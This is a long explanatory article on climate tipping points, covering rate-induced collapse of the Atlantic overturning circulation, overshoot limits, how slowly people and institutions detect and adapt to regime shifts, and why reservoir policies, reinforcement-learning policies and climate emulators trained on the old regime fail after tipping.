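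Doubling the rate from 2.5 to 5 ppm a year barely changed the temperature at which the collapse began. The critical rate in this model therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, and three runs are too few to locate it more precisely.

In the model, the overturning continues as long as surface water in the North Atlantic, between 40 and 65°N, becomes dense enough to sink into the layers that flow back south. Warming makes water less dense, and it affects the surface before the interior. In the slow run, the surface and the interior lost density at the same rate, so surface water could still sink. In the fast runs, the surface lost density faster than the interior, until surface water could no longer sink into those layers.

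Slow warming also brought changes that helped the circulation. More water evaporated from the Atlantic, which left it saltier and therefore denser. Sea ice retreated, so less ice drifted into the sinking region and melted there, and more of the ocean was exposed to cold air. After nearly 800 years, this retreat allowed deep mixing to begin in the Labrador Sea, and the AMOC strengthened by about 3 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a flow of one million cubic metres a second). In the fast runs, there was not enough time for these changes. The ocean lost less heat to the air, the circulation weakened, and less salt arrived from the south, which weakened the circulation further. The input of fresh water from the surface was falling slightly at the time, so it did not start the collapse.

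In the collapsing runs, the formation of dense water at the surface, which sustains the AMOC, fell almost to zero about 100 years before the current dropped below 5 sverdrups. A government that waited for the current to become that weak before acting would be about a century late. Carbon dioxide did not fall during that century in any of these runs, so they don't show whether quickly reversing the rise in carbon dioxide could have saved the circulation.

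Van Westen and colleagues used a much simpler model, which divides the Atlantic into five boxes, to show how the speed of warming can determine whether the AMOC collapses. In this model, it collapses when the fresh water entering the North Atlantic exceeds a limit. That limit falls from 0.486 to 0.342 sverdrups as the air over the region warms by 5°C. The freshwater input starts at 0.45 sverdrups and falls by 0.04 for each degree that the ocean warms. When the air warms by 0.01°C a year, the ocean eventually warms by 3.17°C, which reduces the input to about 0.32, just under the final limit, so the AMOC survives. When the air warms by 0.05°C a year, the limit falls below the input before the ocean has warmed enough to reduce the input, and the AMOC collapses.

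This differs slightly from the exact equation because the fast run does cross a fold, though one that the slow run never reaches. The box model also assumes the helpful effect of ocean warming, so it shows only that such an effect is enough to produce rate-induced tipping.

### How much the experiment proves

Peer review strengthened the evidence for the role of speed. The first version of the paper compared the slow run only with standard emissions scenarios, which also differ in methane and aerosols (fine particles of air pollution). According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that these differences, rather than speed, might explain the collapse, and proposed a faster run with carbon dioxide alone. The team added two such runs. The AMOC collapsed in both, and the reviewer accepted the argument.

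The emissions scenarios fit the argument imperfectly. The AMOC began to collapse at 2.19°C of warming in an intermediate scenario and at 2.78°C in a high one, although warming was faster in the high one. If only speed mattered, the collapse should have begun at a lower temperature in the high scenario. Van Westen and colleagues suspect that the different mix of gases and aerosols explains the result, but they have not established the cause.

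The largest reservation concerns the starting point. Throughout the experiment, the team added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic between 20 and 50°N. That is close to the model's fold under pre-industrial conditions, which lies at about 0.5 sverdrups, or 65 times the present melt from Greenland. The team treats the added water as a correction for known errors that make the simulated AMOC too stable, not as a realistic amount. They told their reviewers that without it, the AMOC in this model does not collapse under rising carbon dioxide. In the intermediate emissions scenario, the AMOC collapses with 0.45 sverdrups of added water but recovers with 0.18.

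The experiment is therefore relevant to the real ocean only if the real AMOC is closer to collapse than the uncorrected model suggests. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, 2026) concludes from observations, models and theory that today's AMOC has more than one stable state. But Dijkstra is also an author of the experiment, so the review is not independent support for it. Even if Dijkstra is right, 0.45 sverdrups may not be the right correction, and the critical rate depends on the size of the correction.

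Checks against other models gave modest support. Under low emissions, the deep Atlantic becomes saltier in most of them, as it did in the slow run, but the changes are small, and in one model the deep water becomes fresher. No one has repeated the slow and fast runs in any of these models.

Van Westen and colleagues also avoid the term "tipping point" for the collapses caused by carbon dioxide. They followed the emissions scenarios only to 2500, and in some other simulations a collapsed AMOC recovers after several centuries with no change in forcing, so the weak state may be temporary. People living through three centuries of a very weak AMOC could hardly tell it from a permanent change, but the difference matters for the theory because rate-induced tipping usually means a move to another lasting regime. In the experiment, which used one adjusted model, the speed of the increase alone determined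 whether the AMOC collapsed on the way to a given level of carbon dioxide.

### Exceeding a threshold and coming back

Where a threshold does exist, it can help if the system responds slowly, because there is more time to reverse the change before the system tips. Climate scientists call temporarily exceeding a threshold an overshoot.

The fold equation shows how long an overshoot can last. Let u be the distance of x from −0.577, the point where the lower regime disappears, and let p be the amount by which m exceeds 0.385. Near the fold, du/dt is approximately p + √3u². Suppose that p rises to a peak R and falls again along a parabola, staying above zero for a time T. With t = 0 at the peak,

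p = R(1 − 4t²/T²)

On the borderline between recovery and tipping, the system moves at a constant speed, u = Rt. It arrives along the stable state and leaves along the unstable one. Putting u = Rt into the equation gives R = R − 4Rt²/T² + √3R²t². This holds at all times only if the last two terms cancel, which requires

R × T² = 4/√3 ≈ 2.3

The system recovers if R × T² is smaller than this value and tips if it is larger. For example, m can exceed the threshold by 0.01 for about 15 time units without tipping the system, but by four times as much (0.04) for only about half as long (7.6 time units).

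*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) derives this law for folds in general, provided that the control parameter changes slowly and peaks smoothly. The paper also tests the law in a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the land and air reflect more than about 53% of incoming sunlight. The modelled monsoon recovered when reflectivity peaked two percentage points above this threshold. It shut down when reflectivity peaked three points above the threshold and stayed above it slightly longer.

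Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, put the law in a form that suits climate targets. Let τ be the time in which the system recovers from a small disturbance at the temperature where warming finally settles. Let χ be the peak exceedance divided by the distance from that final temperature up to the threshold. The system avoids tipping if

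T < 4τ/√χ

The time an element can spend above its threshold without tipping is proportional to its recovery time, τ, so slower elements can stay above it longer. With a threshold of 2.5°C, a peak of 3.5°C and a final temperature of 1.5°C, χ is 1. An element that recovers in 5 years can then spend 20 years above its threshold, and one that recovers in 100 years can spend 400.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues applied this idea to simple models of four tipping elements. With the AMOC's threshold set at 4°C, it collapsed when warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C over some 3,500 years, but not when warming peaked at 6°C and returned in 1,150 years. An ice cap with a threshold of 2°C survived a peak of 3°C if the return took less than 400 years. The Amazon and the monsoon could stay above their thresholds for only decades or even years without tipping.

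*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that for large exceedances, the time allowed shrinks faster than the law predicts. In the worst case, doubling the exceedance halves the time, whereas the law would cut it by only 29%. Random disturbances also make the boundary between recovery and tipping less sharp. Returning to just below the threshold may not be enough, because the system also has to get back across the unstable state, which requires more time at lower temperatures.

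The overshoot study and the carbon dioxide experiment disagree about what keeps the AMOC stable. In the overshoot study, the AMOC has a fixed warming threshold, but it responds slowly enough to survive a peak of 6°C. In the carbon dioxide experiment, it collapses near 2°C because the deep ocean adjusts and salt builds up too slowly to protect it. If the experiment's climate model is right on this point, the overshoot study is not a reliable guide to which long overshoots are safe for the AMOC. Its results are more reliable for ice sheets, because higher temperatures destabilise them directly.

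### What a single warming limit leaves out

The Paris Agreement aims to limit the level of warming to well below 2°C, and to 1.5°C if possible. The risk of tipping also depends on how fast warming rises and how long it stays high, and two paths with the same peak can differ in both.

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2024), in *ESD Ideas*, estimated how the duration of warming affects the number of elements that tip by combining the overshoot law with the thresholds and response times in the 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. If warming settles at 2°C, four to seven elements are likely to tip. If it peaks at 2°C but spends only 100 years above 1.5°C, two to four are likely to tip. For a peak of 3°C, the same time limit reduces the likely number from between eight and eleven to about four. These counts treat every element, including the AMOC, as a fold with a fixed threshold and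 ignore interactions between elements, so the differences between paths are probably more reliable than the totals.

The same calculation suggests that all the elements might avoid tipping if warming peaks below 2.5°C and exceeds 1.5°C for less than 30 years. Such a path appears safer than settling at 2°C, even if it temporarily exceeds that level. But in a symmetric overshoot close to both limits, the planet would have to warm by 1°C in 15 years, about twice the fastest rate now projected, and then cool equally fast. The AMOC experiment suggests that such rapid warming is itself dangerous, and the cooling would need carbon removal on a scale that may not be feasible.

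A limit on the rate of warming could not replace a limit on its level. In the slow run, the planet warmed by only about 0.03°C a decade and the AMOC survived, but the warming reached 5.5°C, far above the estimated thresholds of coral reefs and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Governments would need to limit peak warming, the time spent near the peak and the speed of warming.

Nobody yet has a sound figure for the critical rate of warming. Van Westen and colleagues suggest 0.29°C a decade for the AMOC, close to the projected rates of 0.27 to 0.36°C. They assumed that a collapse would begin at 2.5°C in about 2060 and calculated the average rate of warming between now and then. Because this rate describes only one path to collapse, it doesn't show that slower warming is safe. In their own experiment, the run in which carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 ppm a year warmed by less than 0.2°C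 a decade before carbon dioxide doubled, and the AMOC still collapsed. They consider physical measurements of the ocean more useful than a fixed rate.

For an agent that plans with a Markov decision process, temperature alone therefore does not fully describe the state. Two planets at 2°C have different odds of tipping if the deep ocean has adjusted to the warming on only one of them.

In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the researcher Steven Lade, commenting on the overshoot study, worried that people could misread it as permission to wait a century or more. The AMOC experiment adds a physical reason not to wait, because removing carbon later can shorten an overshoot but cannot slow the warming that came before it. Cutting emissions now reduces the speed of warming, its peak and the time spent above any threshold.

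## When does the climate change faster than people and institutions can adapt?

To adapt to a changed climate, people have to notice the change, decide what to do, and then build, replant or retrain. These steps mostly happen one after another, so their delays add up. For example, few authorities will pay for a new reservoir before they accept that the old one is no longer enough. People can keep up with a tipping element only if the total delay is short compared with the time the element takes to change.

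Some responses are quick. A farmer who grows annual crops can switch at the next sowing, and a dam operator can change the release rule without building anything. Herman, Quinn and colleagues, in *Climate Adaptation as a Control Problem* (2020), note that such operating changes generally cost less than construction and are easier to reverse. But many water plans cover 30 to 50 years, and a dam designed for the wrong climate may last even longer.

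### How long it takes to notice

The dam operator sees only whether the reservoir fills each year, which happens with probability 0.8 in the wet regime and 0.2 in the dry one. The operator could keep a score that rises by one point each year the reservoir fails to fill and falls by one each year it fills, without going below zero, and raise the alarm when the score reaches three. While the probability of filling is still 0.8, a false alarm occurs about once every 135 years. After the probability drops to 0.2, the alarm comes in about four and a half years on average. Raising the alarm at two points would cut that delay to just under three years, but false alarms would then occur about every 30 years.

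Statisticians call this a cumulative sum test. It is a basic tool of quickest-detection theory, which asks how soon an observer can detect a change for a given rate of false alarms. For a measurement such as yearly rainfall, the score for each year is the logarithm of how much more likely that year's value is under the new conditions than under the old. If the yearly values are independent and follow a bell curve, and the mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the score then rises by an average of δ²/2 a year. An alarm threshold of ln(100), or about 4.6, keeps false alarms to one a century or fewer on average. The delay is therefore roughly

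2 ln(100)/δ²

This comes to about 9 years for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 years for half of one.

The formula is an approximation, and it overestimates the detection time because a threshold of ln(100) produces false alarms much less often than once a century. An observer who lowered the threshold until false alarms came once a century would detect the larger shift in only about 6 years and the smaller in about 15. But real observers also face difficulties that the formula ignores. They rarely know the size of the shift in advance, and successive years are often correlated, so each new year adds less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next, the 9-year delay given by the formula rises to 17 years.

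### The whole chain against the speed of tipping

Tipping elements do not change local conditions in one step. Suppose the effect on a yearly measurement grows in a straight line to a total of D standard deviations over T years. The early years then contribute very little to the score, and the time needed to notice is roughly

(6 ln(100) × T²/D²)^(1/3)

The table uses this formula with D = 2 and an assumed further 20 years for deciding and building. The examples are tipping elements whose time to unfold matches the first column, based on central estimates from the 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

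| Time to unfold | Example | Noticed in year | Response ready in year | Change complete by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Coral die-off; end of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea | 9 | 29 | All of it, for 19 years |
| 50 years | AMOC collapse | 26 | 46 | 92% |
| 200 years | Loss of mountain glaciers | 65 | 85 | 43% |
| 2,000 years | Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 300 | 320 | 16% |

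The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but slower tipping elements generally leave more time to respond. If a change takes eight times as long, noticing it takes only four times as long, and building takes no longer than before. For ice sheets, the table also overstates the time needed to notice the change, because several metres of sea-level rise is far more than two standard deviations of the yearly variation in sea level.

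People may have enough time to adapt to a tipping point's effects but much less time to prevent them. Engineers could allow for the 12 to 20 cm of sea-level rise that West Antarctica's collapse would add, on average, during the 80-year life of a sea wall. But a few decades of warming above the threshold may be enough to commit the ice sheet to collapse. By the time it was too late to prevent the full rise, people would have seen only a few centimetres of it.

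Changes in reefs and ocean convection, by contrast, may be over before an ordinary planning process has produced anything, so coastal communities would have to replace a reef's fish and storm protection after losing them. The AMOC lies in between, and its range of 15 to 300 years includes both situations.

### Detection in a real water system

Chen and Herman (2024), in *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, asked when the operators of a real water system could detect that its performance had changed. They simulated eight reservoirs in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin basin through the end of the century, keeping the operating rules fixed. Their 3,492 scenarios combined 97 climate projections, from 31 climate models, with 36 land-use projections. For each year, they counted a change as detected if performance over the latest 30 years was worse than in 1951–2000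 by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level.

The results depended heavily on what the test measured. For water supply reliability, the median date of first detection was 2058, and 14.6% of scenarios had no detection by the end of the century. For flooding, 65.1% of scenarios had no detection by then. Floods are rare and erratic, so even 30 years of data contain too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

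The climate in these scenarios changes gradually, so there is no single starting point from which to measure a delay until detection in 2058. The test also slows detection, because newer years must replace many of the older ones in its 30-year window. By a rough calculation, it would typically take about 13 years to detect a sudden drop of one standard deviation. Encouragingly, the scenarios with the worst supply losses tended to be detected early. For flooding, the detection date had little to do with how severe the flooding became.

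Some of the detections were false or temporary. Supply declined significantly at some point in 85.4% of scenarios, but only 73.2% still had a significant decline by the end of the simulations. Before Chen and Herman corrected for water stored from one year to the next, detections generally came earlier, which they attribute to false positives. They also trained a statistical model to predict detections 10 to 40 years ahead from the system's performance so far. It was fairly good at predicting whether supply would decline within a long period, but not exactly when.

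### The dispute over stationarity

If records reveal a change this late, planners need a working assumption in the meantime. For most of the twentieth century, water engineers assumed that river flows were stationary. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had made this assumption unfit to be the default. The assumption mattered financially because, by their account, the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure meant to last for decades.

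The hydrologists Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) objected in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that a modeller can call a process non-stationary only with a known rule for how its statistics change over time, for example one based on a record of how a city has spread across a catchment. Without such a rule, the modeller is guessing, and the extra parameters make the estimates less certain. If the climate projections behind the model are unreliable, the estimates may also become more biased.

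Suppose an engineer has 50 years of independent flow records and can forecast with either their average or a fitted straight line. If there is no trend, the line does worse because it treats noise as a slope. If there is a trend, the line does better only when the true slope is larger than the typical error in estimating it. With 50 years of data, that requires the mean to have moved by about half a standard deviation over the record. For smaller trends, an engineer who wrongly assumes stationarity will usually make the better forecast.

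*Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) recommends adjusting past records for known changes, then describing the future as stationary but with enough variability to cover every source of change.

In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues conceded that non-stationary models add uncertainty, that every model needs a stationary random part, and that records alone can rarely disprove stationarity when flows have a long memory. They said they had never wanted planners to rely on climate models alone, and admitted that nobody had yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity. But they disagreed that planners should wait for proof from the records. Basic physics implies that warming alters the water cycle, so they thought the more serious risk was missing a real trend still hidden by noise. They added that widening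 the uncertainty for the future, as their critics suggest, already means accepting that the statistics have changed.

Much of this dispute is about a word, since both sides accept wider margins and want to combine physics with statistics. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The detection times support Milly and colleagues on this point, because if a real shift of half a standard deviation can go undetected for decades, a record without a visible trend is weak evidence that nothing has changed. But their critics are right that a poor projection can be worse than no projection.

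Tipping is a problem for both camps, because neither the old average nor a trend fitted to past data anticipates an abrupt change. A stationary model can still allow for one, but only if it treats bad years as clustered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new dam will operate in the dry regime for its whole life. The chance of a failed refill in any one year is then 26%. An engineer who treated the years as independent would put the chance of five failures in a row at about 1 in 840. The true chance is about 1 in 30, because if the regime is dry, the refill is likely to fail in each of those years.

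### What slow learning costs

Economists divide the cost of a changed climate into two parts. One remains after people have adapted as well as they can. The other, called the adjustment cost, lasts only while they are still learning and adapting. In 2005, Kelly, Kolstad and Mitchell estimated the adjustment cost at 1.4% of annual land rents for farmers in five Midwestern US states who work out the new climate from each year's weather. *Learning, Adaptation, and Weather in a Changing Climate* (Moore 2017) recounts that this learning took decades.

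Moore compared two kinds of learner under gradual warming from 2010 to 2050. One estimates whether and how fast the climate is changing, and so can anticipate the next few years. The other expects the average of the past 15 years, much as American crop insurance typically bases expected yields on a ten-year average. Under high emissions, the average error in beliefs over the period, with later errors given less weight, was less than 0.1°C for the first learner, 0.16°C for the second, and 0.45°C for someone who never learned.

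Whether such small errors matter depends on the choices available. A farmer who can move the sowing date by a few days loses little by being slightly wrong, because near the best date the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. But if the choice is between keeping a crop and giving it up, a small error can lead the farmer to choose the wrong option.

Tipping would make the errors larger. The average of the past 15 years lags about eight years behind a steady trend. With warming of 0.03°C a year, this lag produces an error of 0.24°C. If the climate cooled by 3°C in 20 years, the error would grow to 1.2°C, five times as large. Where losses are proportional to the square of the error, they would be 25 times as large. The learner who anticipates trends would recover sooner, but only after seeing enough of the new trend to believe it.

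People seem able to learn trends. In an online game, Moore had 145 Americans choose repeatedly between two crops. The average weather, which players could not see, stayed constant for 10 turns and then changed steadily for 40. Players switched crops 12 turns late when the best time to switch came soon after the change began, but less than 7 turns late when the best time came 12 turns later than that. This suggests that they had begun to anticipate the trend. The statistical evidence is modest, and a ten-minute game leaves out debt, habit and the price of new machinery.

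Actual farms have adapted more slowly. In one historical study that Moore reviews, American farms took decades to adjust fully to the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion disaster of the 1930s. In another, Indian farmers adapted to shifts in the monsoon over 10 to 20 years, and then only partly. At that pace, an AMOC collapse at the fast end of its range could be complete before farmers had caught up.

Better information can shorten the first step. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, ran an experiment across 250 Indian villages, giving farmers in some of them a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. These farmers revised their expectations, and those whose forecast was better than they had expected cultivated more. But this forecast covered one season, and forecasters could learn from records of past monsoons. Nobody can offer farmers a comparable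 forecast of a tipping point.

### Farming after an AMOC collapse

Faster learning would not help much if every available response were too expensive. The most detailed evidence on adapting to an AMOC collapse comes from a 2020 study of British farming by Ritchie, Smith and colleagues. They fitted a model of how farmers choose between crops and grassland to decades of data on 2 km squares, then ran it to 2080 with and without a collapse between 2030 and 2050. They chose those dates for the experiment and describe such an early, fast collapse as unlikely.

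| By 2080 | No collapse | Collapse | Collapse, with irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of farmland under crops (32% in 2020) | 36% | 7% | 38% |
| Yearly change in value of output | +£40 million | −£346 million | +£79 million |
| Yearly cost of irrigation | – | – | £807 million |

Most of the loss comes from drought. Average growing-season rainfall falls by 123 mm from 445 mm after the collapse, which does far more damage to arable farming than the 3.4°C of cooling. Irrigation would save the crops, but it would cost about ten times as much as the gain in output. More than half the country would need it, and the water would have to be stored from one season to the next or transferred from the wetter north and west.

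Very little of the £346 million is an adjustment cost. Farmers in the model respond to the average weather of the previous 30 years, and by 2080 all of those years come after the collapse. The figure is therefore roughly the loss that remains after farmers have adapted, and it leaves out losses from the decades when they were still planting for the old climate. Ritchie and colleagues also hold food prices constant and ignore harsher winters and storms, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound. Another weakness is that the model uses farmers' choices in Britain's existing climate to predict their choices in one the country has not experienced.

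Places with good farming climates may be the least prepared. ClimateChangePost's *The world needs to step up adaptation to ensure global food security* describes projections in which adaptation and rising incomes offset only about a quarter of global crop losses in 2050 and a third in 2100. The heaviest projected losses are in today's breadbaskets, where farmers have had little need to adapt.

Northern Europe has started to discuss the AMOC, but mostly in reports. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *A Nordic Perspective on AMOC Tipping* grew out of a workshop in Finland in October 2025. In it, researchers from the Swedish weather agency (SMHI) and other Nordic institutes call for stronger emission cuts, better monitoring and more preparedness, according to SMHI's *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026). UArctic (2026), a network of northern universities, notes that Nordic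 countries have so far drawn up their adaptation plans without considering tipping points.

Rost (2026), in *Sweden's Food System Vulnerability to AMOC Collapse*, interviewed ten climate scientists, ten agricultural scientists and ten social workers who help people in need of food. The scientists thought that an AMOC collapse could plausibly lead to famine in Sweden. The social workers reported having no protocols or training for a food shortage, though ten people are too few to represent the whole welfare system. Sweden could write such protocols before anyone detects a collapse, which would remove that part of the delay in responding.

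## Why does a policy learned before a tipping point fail after it?

Until someone notices that a tipping element has changed, farmers, dam operators and trained programs keep using policies from the old regime. These policies can fail for three connected reasons. First, observations from one regime contain little information about the other. Second, a policy tuned to the old transition probabilities can lose more value the further those probabilities shift and the longer its planning horizon. Third, the policy's confidence in its actions does not drop, because nothing in its training marked the new situation as different.

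### What the old regime leaves out

Suppose an analyst observes the fold system at rest in its lower regime at two values of the control parameter m. The state is −1.00 at m = 0 and about −0.88 at m = 0.2. A straight line through these points predicts about −0.76 at m = 0.4. The true state there is about +1.16, because the lower regime disappears at m = 0.385.

More data from the lower regime hardly help, because any smooth curve fitted to the lower states continues their trend. If the analyst adds an observation at m = 0.3, where the state is about −0.79, and fits a parabola through all three points, the prediction becomes −0.67.

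An analyst who models how the system moves, rather than where it rests, is in principle better placed. If the analyst knows that dx/dt is a cubic function of x, four exact measurements of dx/dt at one value of m determine the whole function, including the part that creates the upper regime. But if the four measurements are all taken near the lower state, at x = −1.15, −1.05, −0.95 and −0.85, and each has a typical error of 0.001, the typical error in the predicted rate at x = 1.16 is about 7.5, although none of the measured rates at m = 0 is larger than 0.4. Even with the right form of equation, the analyst needs information about its coefficients from outside the old regime.

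### How much value a shift can cost

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider one policy in two Markov decision processes that share their states and actions but have different transition probabilities and rewards. Let V be the expected total reward when each reward lies between 0 and 1 and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. From any starting state,

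|V_old − V_new| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest change in any state's expected reward, and ε_T is the largest change in the transition probabilities from any state, summed as absolute changes over all possible next states. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that moves to different next states. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the policy plans, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps for γ = 0.95.

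The transition term grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can occur at any step and its consequences can last for the rest of the horizon.

For large shifts, this limit is far too high because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr derive the lowest limit that holds in every case:

|V_old − V_new| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

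The table applies both limits to the dam. It assumes that the refill probability changes by the same amount for every water level and release, and that the reward in each state stays the same.

| Refill probability | Horizon (years) | Standard limit | Tight limit | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.79 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.80 to 0.79 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 20 | 38 | 13.1 | 20 |
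| 0.80 to 0.20 | 20 | 228 | 18.4 | 20 |

For a small shift, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the limit. For the shift from the wet to the dry regime, the standard limit is useless because it is more than eleven times the largest possible total. The tight limit still allows a fall of 92% of that total.

These figures are upper limits on the error in the policy's expected reward. Lobel and Parr show that keeping the old policy, instead of switching to the best policy for the new environment, loses at most twice that limit. After the dam's regime change, twice the limit is too high to rule out losing all of the reward.

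The example that reaches the tight limit looks much like tipping. In one environment, a good state with a reward of 1 lasts forever. In the other, it has probability ε_T/2 at each step of changing permanently to a state with a reward of 0. With a 1% chance of that change each year and a 20-year horizon, the expected total reward falls from 20 to 16.8.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose a generous release earns 1 if the reservoir refills and 0 if it does not, while holding water back earns 0.6 either way. When the refill probability is 0.8, the generous release is better. If the probability falls to 0.7, the operator earns less on average, but the generous release is still better, so the operator loses nothing by not switching. If it falls to 0.2, the old policy earns an average of 0.2 a year, when holding water back would earn 0.6.

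Losses also depend on which states the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the learned model.

A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about the dry regime and still produce an excellent policy while the region stays wet, so good results before tipping are not evidence that the policy will work afterwards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that the dependence on the horizon is tight, meaning sharper mathematics can't reduce it, so improvement has to come from how the simulator is trained.

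### Confidence outside the training range

A policy prescribes an action even in unfamiliar circumstances. If it depends only on the water level and the season, it prescribes the same water release for a given level and season before and after the tipping point. If a program has also learned to estimate its future reward, that estimate doesn't change either.

Adding a margin of error to each prediction may not help, because the margin usually comes from the same data and assumptions. Suppose the analyst has 50 observations of the fold system, spread evenly between m = 0 and m = 0.2 and scattered around the lower state with a standard deviation of 0.05. A fitted line gives a 95% prediction range of about −0.89 to −0.64 at m = 0.4. The true state is about 30 standard errors from the centre of that range. The calculation accounts for scatter and the small number of observations, but it is valid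 only if the line continues beyond m = 0.2.

If the analyst instead treated every value of m above 0.2 as unfamiliar, that rule alone would not let them distinguish harmless extrapolation from disastrous extrapolation. If m rises steadily, every year after it passes 0.2 is unfamiliar, including the year when m reaches 0.3 and the line is wrong by only 0.03.

### Reservoir policies fitted to past floods

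Trained reservoir policies show a mild form of this failure even when the climate stays the same. Engineers often use policy search, in which a computer adjusts an operating rule until it performs as well as possible on a record of river flows. Brodeur, Steinschneider and Herman note in *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search* that such policies tend to overfit, meaning they depend too closely on the record's particular sequence of floods and droughts. For California's Folsom Reservoir, they generated alternative sequences by resampling flows, using a reconstruction of the river's distant past. Some ways of combining policies improved results on unfamiliar flows, as did selecting policies on data held back from training.

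*Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem at 14 Californian reservoirs. The policies use 14-day forecasts, each with 40 possible outcomes, and release water when too many outcomes would push storage above a limit. Training on data from 2013–2023 set the risk tolerance and the storage limit. On the full record, the policies increased average storage by 8.1% of capacity without exceeding the maximum safe release.

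The team then left out one year at a time, retrained the policies and tested them on the missing year. Policies at three reservoirs now exceeded the safe release on 20 days: 12 at Pine Flat and seven at Pardee in 2017, and one at Exchequer in 2023. These failures occurred when several floods arrived in quick succession and the training data contained nothing of similar size.

Eleven of the 14 reservoirs passed the test. To fix the other three, Taylor and colleagues used the largest three-day inflows from 1994–2013 to restrict how far training could raise the storage limit. No reservoir then exceeded its safe release, and average storage fell by only 4%. But this remedy relied on records of older floods from much the same climate, and operators will have no such records for a regime that has not yet occurred.

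CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026), a later study of Lake Oroville, went beyond the historical record by enlarging four past floods to the size expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years. In these tests, nearly all the forecast-based policies could manage floods below the 300-year size with much less empty space than the reservoir now reserves. Training on artificial forecasts with varied errors seemed to make policies more robust. Taylor and co-workers also found that leaving the largest historical flood out of training did no harm if the policy gave enough priority to avoiding floods. A cautious policy can therefore handle some floods beyond those it was trained on, at least when they are larger versions of old ones.

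A longer training record does not necessarily contain more varied conditions. Campo Carrera and Udias (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management*, trained a program to run a hydropower plant in Ecuador on an artificial inflow series covering 1950–2015. They built the series with a resampling method that preserved the average, variability and timing of observed flows. The program increased economic gains by up to 9.43% over historical operations in a ten-year validation period. This is good evidence that the program works in the existing climate, but its 65 years of training data do not include any other climate.

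### Learned weather and climate models

Machine-learned weather and climate models can supply both the forecasts that policies use and the simulators that policies are trained in. If these models fail outside their training range, their errors carry over to the policies.

In 2025, Sun and co-workers asked whether AI weather models can predict tropical cyclones of a kind absent from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites their work among evaluations that found substantial weaknesses on severe cyclones and record-breaking weather, but its own results are more favourable. It compares three recent models that give probabilities rather than a single forecast across 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than worldwide. Newer models are clearly better at extremes, but these cyclones occurred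 in the present climate, so the result does not show how the models would perform in a different one.

Tests of climate emulators, which imitate slower physics-based models, involve larger changes. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes an emulator of the atmosphere trained on simulations with several concentrations of carbon dioxide. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that it accurately reproduced the settled climate at three times the starting concentration, a level absent from its training data but within the range they covered. It also did reasonably well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, to four times its initial level, but fell short when carbon dioxide changed abruptly.

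A likely reason is that carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rise together in slow simulations. After an abrupt increase, carbon dioxide is high while the ocean is still cool, a combination the emulator had little chance to learn. A related emulator wrongly predicted that land would cool when the ocean surface warmed uniformly. Models can thus fail on a new combination of conditions even if each condition appeared in training.

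Building physical laws into a model may help. Chapman (2025) constrained the *CAMulator* emulator to conserve mass, water and energy, and judged these constraints necessary for accuracy. The emulator adjusted to oceans 2°C and 4°C warmer than those it had trained on, though its response to the larger warming appeared too weak. Conservation laws hold in every regime, so they are more dependable than fitted patterns. But they do not determine which regime the system will enter, because the fold equation could satisfy every such law and still have two stable states.

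*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) uses differences between seasons as a stand-in for long-term climate change and finds that even these make leading emulators that combine physics with machine learning systematically less accurate. Seasonal change is a convenient test because observations of it are plentiful, but it takes place within one regime.

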